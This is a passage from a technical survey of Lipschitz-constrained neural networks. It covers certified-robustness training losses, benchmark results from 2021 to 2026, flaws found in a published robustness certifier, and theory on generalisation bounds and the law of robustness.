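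Prach and Lampert's remedy adds a temperature $t$ to the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by an offset $m$. With two classes, the pull on an image with margin $M$ becomes $1/(1+e^{(M-m)/t})$. If $m=0.2$ and $t=0.25$, the pull on the image with a margin of 1 is 8% of the pull on the one with a margin of 0.2.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) turns certification into classification by adding an "abstain" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2\,\epsilon L$, where $L$ is the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. With $L=1$, a radius of 36/255 and top two scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the abstain class has the highest score, 2.1, so the network gives no certified answer. If the runner-up scores 1.7 instead, the abstain class scores 1.9, and the network certifies its answer. Training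 with the ordinary loss on all the classes, including "abstain", therefore targets accuracy and certification together. A later version, EMMA, adjusts the score of each wrong class separately, so that training focuses on the closest competing class.

Another proposal subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss for each correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues object that this term's gradient jumps where the margin crosses zero and that the term can dominate the rest of the loss. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore puts less weight on increasing an image's margin once it is well above the target, leaving more capacity for the other images.

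The choice of loss can strongly affect both accuracy and certified accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10, changing only one setting of the loss. With one value, the network classified 93.2% of unaltered test images correctly and certified none of them at a radius of 36/255. With another, it classified 76.8% correctly and certified 61.7%.

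### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The table gives a selection, in per cent, of the published CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues collected. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images. LiResNet is a residual network that limits its Lipschitz constant with a penalty based on power iteration, and BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from their reflection layers. The networks in the last four rows were also trained on images that an image generator made in the style of CIFAR-10.

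| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layers (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| Unified algebraic layers (2023) | 236 million | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
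| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, wider | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| Cayley layers, newer training | 68 million | yes | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| Reflection layers | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, widest | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

The ranking by certified accuracy depends on the radius. Among the networks trained without generated images, the almost-orthogonal one has the lowest clean accuracy and is well behind the leaders at 36/255, but it has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255.

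Scores on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, are much lower. The radius is again 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

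With separate networks trained for a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images and LiResNet certified 14.2%. LipNeXt is the newest image classifier described in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial.

### Where the gains came from

The certificate, the formulas for orthogonal layers and the sorting function that replaced ReLU came from theory, but most of the improvement in certified accuracy since 2021 came from engineering. The clearest evidence is a comparison by Lai and colleagues, who trained networks with seven ways of constraining the layers, all with generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers, which had scored 61.4% in 2021, reached 77.7%. Their formula had not changed, so the extra 16 points came from the network's design and size, the loss and the data.

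*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compared 1-Lipschitz layers by memory use, speed and certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert report that the study found quite similar certified accuracy for methods with very different memory and computation needs. Brau and colleagues report that residual connections also improved performance in the study. Designers were already using residual connections by 2025, when a theorem showed that residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. The theorem explains why residual connections need not reduce performance, but it doesn't predict how much they improve it.

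Hu and colleagues varied width alone, which makes its effect easier to isolate. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, widening the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. They attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, widening from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at both radii. On 400 ImageNet classes with a radius of 1, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while extra depth stopped helping beyond 64 layers.

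LipNeXt's optimiser made this growth practical. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network took 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on one eight-processor machine, compared with 10.5 minutes for an 86-million-parameter BRONet. But the larger network, with about 23 times as many parameters, beat the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point at 36/255.

Generated images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10, three times the gain from quadrupling its size without them.

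The tables show the score a particular network, trained in a particular way, reaches at one radius on one dataset, but not why it reaches that score. LiResNet beat the best earlier network by 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with about a third of the parameters, but it differed in both architecture and loss, so the table does not separate their effects. The 2023 layer beat convex potential layers of the same size by 14 points at 108/255 but had 5 points less clean accuracy, a pattern that a change of loss alone can produce.

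### Why more data helps

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, making proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less.

The trend can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it weakens earlier if the network stays the same size. A million generated images is 20 times CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 4.3 doublings, so the rule predicts a gain of about 22 points. The best model they cite used a million generated images and a better design, and reached 78.1%, about 16 points above their own result on the original data.

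Prach and Lampert offer a theoretical reason why robustness needs so much data. Suppose an input has $d-1$ coordinates that are each 1 or −1 and a last coordinate of tiny size. The label is an arbitrary function of the first $d-1$ coordinates, and the sign of the last coordinate reveals it. An ordinary classifier can use that sign and always be right. An attacker can erase the last coordinate with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function. With 1,000 examples and $d=17$, the examples cover at most 1.5% of the 65,536 combinations, and any method can only guess on the rest. Prach and Lampert prove that for every size of training set there are problems of this kind on which no method gets more than 51% robust accuracy on average, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

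CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Its images can be split into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 512 directions hold about 98% of the variation. An ordinary network given only the remaining 2% classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% at a radius of 36/255, no better than guessing. Much of what ordinary networks rely on is therefore too faint for a robust network to use.

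The same experiments changed their view of the main obstacle. Their earlier paper, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), held that such networks struggle more to fit the training data than to generalise. The later work found that a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network could fit nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images with a certified radius of 1, given 3,000 passes through the data and no random alterations to the images, but did far worse on test images. This is hard to reconcile with Lai and colleagues' emphasis on limited capacity, at least for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. The overfitting that Hu and colleagues saw in their wider networks supports the same conclusion. Capacity may matter more on ImageNet, where every increase in width that Hu and colleagues tried helped.

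### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training offers no guarantee. Its best result on CIFAR-10 is about 74% accuracy under attack, which Brau and colleagues credit to Bartoldson and others, who trained on 300 million generated images and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The same work predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

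This 74% is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, because Bartoldson and others limited the attacker in the infinity-norm, while the certified scores use the 2-norm. Neither set of allowed attacks contains the other. The usual infinity-norm limit of 8/255 allows changes with a 2-norm of up to 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius of 36/255. But an attacker limited to 36/255 in the 2-norm may change a single input value by the full 36/255, which the infinity-norm limit forbids.

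Attacks can overstate robustness and certificates can understate it, so the true value for a given network and radius lies between the two scores. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, measured both on one handwritten-digit network trained with the abstain class. At a radius of 0.3 in the 2-norm, they certified 95.74% of its answers as stable, while several attacks failed to change 97.46%. For a network trained to have large margins, the certified score can therefore be close to the upper bound from attacks.

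Randomised smoothing, another way to get certificates, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* notes that it can need 100,000 copies per image. A Lipschitz network gives its certificate after one ordinary evaluation.

### Certifiers that gave false guarantees

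Flaws in the code that computes a certificate can make the certificate wrong. Tobler and colleagues examined the published code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and found three ways to make it certify answers that were not robust.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, with no robustness training, to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged. After this rescaling, the certification code wrongly reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 that the code had certified.

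The fault was in the power iteration, which should divide its vector by the vector's length after each round. To avoid dividing by zero, the code first added $10^{-9}$ to the length. When a layer's weights are small, the length can be smaller than $10^{-9}$, so each round shrinks the vector and the code returns a spectral norm that is too low. For a layer with the single weight $10^{-5}$, it returned $9.4\times10^{-6}$.

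A second error made the code certify, at every radius, the answer for any input whose scores were all equal. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, so the smallest change can alter the answer. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three image classifiers they tried. The remaining weakness came from rounding. With weights near $10^{-38}$, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified everything.

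Even without such errors, power iteration underestimates the spectral norm. In the earlier example, its first estimate of 2.86 for a norm of 3 would make the certified radius 5% too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm. Each round replaces $M$ by $M^{\top}M$, which squares the singular values and so makes the largest one more dominant. Taking a root at the end undoes the squaring. For singular values 3 and 1, the estimates are 3.162 with no rounds, 3.009 after one and 3.0001 after two.

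They wrote a certifier based on Gram iteration in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code, and proved that it never certifies an answer that could change. On networks they had trained honestly with the abstain class, its certified accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.22 points below that of the flawed code. The errors therefore probably inflated such scores only slightly, but they would matter to anyone relying on a network from an untrusted source.

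The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which excludes all the leading networks in the tables above. Its CIFAR-10 network had 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141, and computing the network's Lipschitz bounds took 19 hours. The proof also assumes that the network calculates exactly, although real networks round their numbers. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds more coarsely than the usual 32-bit arithmetic.

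## What has been proved about generalisation and network size

The margin certificate is a short proof that a Lipschitz constraint can guarantee robustness, but there is no comparably simple argument for why the constraint should improve accuracy on new data. Such an argument would have to show that a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't memorise its training set. Whether the network can memorise it depends on the number of parameters and the dimension of the data as well as on the constant.

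### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Take $n$ training inputs and toss a coin for each one to get a label $s_i$ of $1$ or $-1$. Then pick the function in the set $\mathcal F$ that agrees best with these labels, and average its agreement over all possible tosses:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{s}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i f(x_i).$$

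If $\mathcal F$ contains a single function, the complexity is 0, because random labels agree with that function as often as they disagree, on average. If $\mathcal F$ can produce every pattern of $1$ and $-1$ on the inputs, the complexity is 1. If $\mathcal F$ contains only the constant functions $1$ and $-1$, the complexity is 0.5 on two inputs and about 0.08 on a hundred.

A standard theorem turns this number into a bound on the generalisation gap. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the set satisfies

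$$\text{loss on new data}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+2\,\mathfrak R+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R$ is the complexity of the set of losses that the functions produce.

For a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$, suppose that $w$ has length at most $B$ and each input has length at most $r$. The $w$ that best fits the coin tosses points along $\sum_i s_ix_i$, which has a typical length of at most $r\sqrt n$, so the complexity is at most $Br/\sqrt n$. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs. Since the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the length of $w$, a Lipschitz constraint is enough to guarantee a small gap for linear functions once $n$ is much larger than $(Br)^2$.

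Large networks can fit random labels perfectly, as Zhang and others showed in 2017, so the set of all networks of such a size has a complexity close to 1. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the set of their losses has half that complexity, and the theorem doubles it again. The resulting upper bound on the error rate is about 1 or more. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. A useful bound has to cover a smaller set of networks, defined by some property that networks have when they learn from real labels.

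### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, chose a property based on the product of the spectral norms. Consider a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and no added constants. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, the following holds for every such network and every $\gamma>0$:

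$$\text{error on new data}\ \le\ \text{share of training inputs with margin}\le\gamma\ +\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln w+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$R=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\sigma(W_i)\ \cdot\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{b_i}{\sigma(W_i)}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The margin here is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a misclassified input. The threshold $\gamma$ can be chosen freely. Raising it shrinks the complexity term but makes more training inputs count as failures.

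$\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. If every input has length $r$, then $\|X\|/n=r/\sqrt n$, as in the linear case. The width of the widest layer, $w$, affects the bound only through a logarithm. The last term allows for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms.

The quantity $R$, called the spectral complexity, is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant times a correction. For each layer, $b_i$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W_i-M_i$, where $M_i$ is a reference matrix fixed in advance. $M_i$ can be zero for an ordinary network. The identity is a better choice for a residual network, because $b_i$ is then small if the layer changes its input only a little.

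The product of the spectral norms appears because the proof approximates every network in the set by one from a finite list. It replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from the list, which slightly changes that layer's output. Each later layer can multiply the size of this change by up to its spectral norm. To keep the final error small, a larger product requires a finer and therefore longer list, which increases the complexity.

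Suppose a small network has three 10 by 10 weight matrices, each with rows of length 1 and a spectral norm of 2. It classifies 10,000 training inputs of length 1, all with a margin above $\gamma=1$. If every $M_i$ is zero, then $b_i/\sigma(W_i)=10/2=5$ and the correction is $3^{3/2}\times5\approx26$. The product of norms is 8, so $R\approx208$. Dividing by $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ gives a complexity term of about 2.1, even without the logarithms and constants, so the bound on the error rate is above 1.

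With ten such matrices, the correction rises only to 158, but the product rises to 1,024. The complexity term is now about 1,600, and bringing it below 1 would take about 26 billion training inputs. The network has only 1,000 weights, so a bound based on counting them would be far smaller.

Rescaling the weights doesn't tighten the bound. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies both the product of the norms and the margins by 8, so their ratio stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the margin without the norms would be false, because rescaling can make the margins arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

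Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare networks rather than to predict an error rate. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of norms followed the generalisation gap closely at first, but kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but margins divided by $R\|X\|/n$ were clearly smaller for random labels. On this normalised scale, CIFAR-100 looked as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference to the normalised margins. These comparisons suggest that the bound depends on the right quantities, but they don't make its numerical value any smaller.

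### Bounds that grow while the error falls

A bound that is far too large can still be useful if it rises and falls with the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether existing bounds do this by varying the number of training images, $m$. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits, one image per step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, and the bounds of Bartlett et al. and Neyshabur et al. grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Ten times as many images therefore cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of 4.8 or more.

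The failure was less severe with larger batches. Still, a cruder bound based on the number of parameters at least falls as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the training set size, while the norm-based bounds contain quantities that grow with $m$.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem may be uniform convergence, the method that all these bounds use. Such a bound requires that, for nearly every possible training set, *every* function in the chosen set has about the same error on that training set as on new data. They show that the method can fail even in its most favourable version, where the chosen set contains only the functions that the training algorithm produces.

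Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts. The first is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The second is noise, a Gaussian vector in $D$ dimensions with a typical length of $\sqrt{32}$. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives the weights $2mu$ for the first part and $\sum_i y_ix_i'$ for the second, where $x_i'$ is the noise in training input $i$.

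On a new input, the first part contributes $2mu\cdot2yu=4y$ to the score, which has the correct sign. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{1024\,m/D}$. With $m=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$ this is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies roughly one new input in 25,000. On a training input, the weights also contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds about $32y$ and brings the score to about $36y$.

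Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input while keeping the labels changes the score to $4y-32y=-28y$, so the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small fraction of possible datasets, but it must ignore the same ones for every function. Because that fraction is small, some dataset and its altered version both remain. The classifier trained on the original dataset has an error near 0 on new data and an error of 100% on the altered version, so the bound on the difference between the two errors can't be much below 1.

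Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in a trained two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to separate two classes lying on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of these points. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training data, which hardly affect the test error but make the bound useless.

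The result covers particular examples and two-sided bounds, so it doesn't show that uniform convergence fails for every network. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work if training includes explicit regularisation. A Lipschitz constraint is a form of explicit regularisation, so their argument doesn't rule out good bounds for constrained networks.

### Smoothness alone and the dimension of the data

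One could drop the weights from the bound entirely and use only the Lipschitz constant of the function. Finlay and colleagues prove a result of this kind for training with a penalty on the true Lipschitz constant. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$ inside the space of all inputs. With high probability, the average of any $K$-Lipschitz function over $n$ training inputs is then within about

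$$C\,K\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/(k+2)}$$

of its average over the whole distribution. They use this to prove that the trained function converges, as $n$ grows, to the one that training on unlimited data would give. The rate doesn't depend on the number of layers, so it avoids the exploding product.

Instead, the bound gets much weaker as the dimension $k$ grows. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes $2^{k+2}$ times as much data, which is 4,096 times as much for $k=10$ and about four trillion times for $k=40$. Finlay and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a harder proof improves the exponent to $1/k$, which helps little.

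No proof based on smoothness alone can do much better in high dimensions, because points there are far apart. If random points on a unit sphere are all at least 1 apart, as they almost certainly are in a high-dimensional space, a 2-Lipschitz function can fit any labels of $1$ and $-1$ on them. The set of all 2-Lipschitz functions therefore has Rademacher complexity 1 on these points, the largest possible value for functions between $-1$ and $1$. This supports the speculation, which Gouk and colleagues reported, that Lipschitz continuity alone cannot guarantee generalisation.

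A network, however, can't compute every 2-Lipschitz function. It has a limited number of parameters.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, combined smoothness with network size. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions better than the noise should allow. They prove that its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order

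$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known, and $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the average squared training error falls below $\sigma^2$. Fitting $n$ labels at all takes roughly $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$ takes roughly $nd$.

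The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, so $\sigma^2$ is positive. Otherwise a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly just by being right.
- The $p$ parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. Precisely, for every $L$-Lipschitz function and every $t$, the probability that $f(x)$ differs from its average by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, for some fixed $c$.

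Gaussian data scaled to a typical length of 1 satisfy isoperimetry with $c=1$, and data distributed uniformly on a sphere satisfy it with a different constant. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, which are closer to a dataset with several classes.

The proof begins by splitting each label into its expected value, given the input, and a noise part $z_i$. With high probability, a model can fit better than the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise, with the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ at least $\epsilon/4$. By isoperimetry, the outputs of any one fixed $L$-Lipschitz function vary by only about $L/\sqrt d$ around their mean. The mean adds little to the correlation because the $z_i$ average to nearly zero. Multiplying the variations by independent noise and averaging over $n$ inputs leaves a correlation of about $L/\sqrt{nd}$.

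This is for one function, and training searches through many. The best of $N$ functions does better than a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log N}$. With $p$ bounded parameters, a finite list of functions approximates the whole family, and $\log N$ is about $p$ up to logarithmic factors. The largest correlation with the noise is therefore about $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. For this to reach the order of $\epsilon$, the constant $L$ must be at least of the order $\epsilon\sqrt{nd/p}$. (A more careful argument gives the extra factor $1/\sigma$.)

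Rademacher complexity measures correlation with random labels, so the same reasoning yields a generalisation bound. Bubeck and Sellke prove that for $L$-Lipschitz functions with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the complexity is at most of the order $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, or $1/\sqrt n$ if that is larger. A bound that ignored smoothness would be of the order $\sqrt{p/n}$. For a 1-Lipschitz model on inputs with 784 dimensions, the Lipschitz bound is up to 28 times smaller. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a Lipschitz constraint to reduce the generalisation gap, and the effect depends jointly on the constant, the parameter count and the geometry of the data.

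### A calculation for handwritten digits

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has $n=60{,}000$ training images with $d=28^2=784$ pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. But the images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke expect a smaller effective dimension to replace $d$, and they consider values from 15 to 150. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$, leaving out the noise, logarithms and constants, in units where an image has length about 1.

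| Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ with $d=784$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ with $d=15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Bubeck and Sellke compared this law with the adversarial training experiments of Madry and others, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Under the law, a smooth fit needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experiments than the tens of thousands suggested by counting one parameter per training image, although the law's estimate depends on the effective dimension, which can be chosen from a wide range.

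Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained for robustness had at most about one billion. The largest LipNeXt has two billion, still well below that range.

They rightly call the comparison highly speculative. Madry and others measured accuracy on attacked test images, with attacks limited in the infinity-norm, whereas the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm. The noise level of a dataset like MNIST is also unclear.

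The constants are a further problem. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with explicit constants, which include a factor of $1/512$ and a logarithm of at least 3.9 that multiplies $p$. With MNIST's $n$ and $d$, Gaussian data, 10,000 parameters and the largest possible $\epsilon$ of 1, this version gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.07. That is weaker than the lower bound of 1 that holds for any function that rises from $-1$ to $1$ between two points of a sphere of radius 1. Peter didn't try to optimise the constants, and the true ones may be much better. But for a dataset of this size, the proved law describes how the required Lipschitz constant scales and doesn't yet give a useful bound on it.

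### Large enough is not always robust

The law gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. When $p$ reaches $nd$, the limit no longer rules out a robust fit, but the constant can still be enormous. Bubeck and Sellke show that robust fits of this size exist. One can place a smooth bump of the right height on each training point, which takes $n(d+1)$ parameters to record the points and their labels. With fewer parameters, one can first project the data onto fewer dimensions, and the resulting constants nearly match the law over its whole range. The law is therefore close to the best possible, but these constructions do not show that training a network will find such a fit.

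Results for two simplified kinds of network differ sharply. Peter reports that Bombari and others proved in 2023 that random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer of a random network, stay fragile however many parameters they have. Another model, which approximates a very wide network by a linear one, reaches the robustness that the law allows once $p$ is on the order of $nd$, provided its nonlinear function is symmetric about zero. So size is necessary for robustness, but whether it is sufficient depends on the architecture and the training. Vardi and colleagues' proof that gradient flow can find fragile networks even where robust ones exist supports this.

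The law applies only to models whose error is below the noise level, so stopping training once the error reaches that level avoids it. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid it, because the size of the original network improves the trade-off only by a logarithmic factor.

The general theorem gives a weaker limit for deeper networks, $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$ for a network with $D$ layers. If the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most $\bar B$, counting factors below 1 as 1, the limit becomes $\sqrt{nd/(p\log\bar B)}$, and the dependence on depth almost disappears. Spectral normalisation controls this product more or less strictly, so it largely removes depth as a way around the law.

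### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The assumption that parameters aren't too large is not just a convenience. A single real number with enough digits can encode which function to use from an immense list, and Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that exploits this. One adjustable parameter lets it fit at least three quarters of the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$. Two-layer networks were the original subject of the law. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a two-layer network with $m$ neurons needs a constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$ to fit $n$ random labels, however large its weights. (Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so this is the same formula.)

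Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous nonlinear activation function made of straight pieces. The usual proof approximates every choice of parameters by one from a finite list, which is impossible if the parameters can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo instead uses a finite list of functions.

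Each ReLU neuron bends the function along one flat boundary, where the neuron's input changes sign. At a typical point on that boundary, all the other neurons are locally linear, so the slope jumps by that neuron's coefficient. If the function is $L$-Lipschitz, its slope in any direction lies between $-L$ and $L$, so the jump is at most $2L$.

Huge weights can therefore cancel only if their neurons share a boundary. For example, $10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-(10^6-1)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which has a weight of 1. If the neurons bend at different places, as in $10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.001)$, the function has a slope of a million between those places. Every $L$-Lipschitz two-layer network thus has an equivalent form with bounded weights, and the earlier argument applies to that form.

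The limit also depends only on the number of distinct kinks, so redundant neurons can't improve it. The question remains open in general for smooth nonlinear functions. With them, two neurons with huge weights of opposite sign and slightly different inputs can add up to a function that changes slowly, so the original weights have no bounded equivalent.

### Other losses and other data

The original law covers squared error, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a family of losses that includes both. The Bregman divergence for a convex function $\phi$ is the height of $\phi(y)$, where $y$ is the label, above the tangent to $\phi$ at the prediction. With $\phi(t)=t^2$ this is the squared error. With negative entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,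 which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the prediction. For all these losses the best prediction is the average label, so the expected loss splits into label noise and the model's own error. The proof of the law uses this split.

For models with $K$ outputs, their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. Peter improves this to $1/\sqrt K$ for squared error, so with ten outputs the bound is weaker by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. Peter also proves the law for data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows and for inputs that form a Markov chain instead of being independent. In both cases the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ still holds, under extra conditions on the sample size.

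The law is much weaker without an assumption like isoperimetry. For any bounded data, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order $\epsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $\sqrt d$. They also prove a bound of order $\epsilon n^{1/d}$ for models of any size. For MNIST, $n^{1/d}$ is $60{,}000^{1/784} \approx 1.01$, and even an effective dimension of 15 raises it to only 2.1.

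Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between their law and accuracy under attack on new data as a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approach it through the gap between attacked training data and attacked test data. Suppose a model is $L$-Lipschitz, has an average squared error of $a$ on clean training data, and faces an attacker who can move each input by $\rho$. The attack changes each output by at most $L\rho$, so the error on attacked training data is at most $(\sqrt a+L\rho)^2$. On new data the error is at least the noise level $\sigma^2$, attacked or not. The gap is therefore at least

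$$\sigma^2-(\sqrt a+L\rho)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $a=0.04$, $\rho=0.1$ and $L=1$, the gap is at least 0.16. With $L=3$ the formula gives 0 and so guarantees nothing.

A model that fits noise smoothly thus looks much more robust on its training data than it will be on new data. From this gap and the Rademacher complexity of Lipschitz functions, More and colleagues derive the same limit of order $n^{1/d}$ as Wu, Huang and Zhang. If they consider only functions with a small loss, the limit also depends on $\rho$. They make no assumption about the shape of the data, so their limit is also weak in high dimensions. Their result doesn't show that a smaller Lipschitz constant improves accuracy on attacked test data.

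### Distance to the decision boundary

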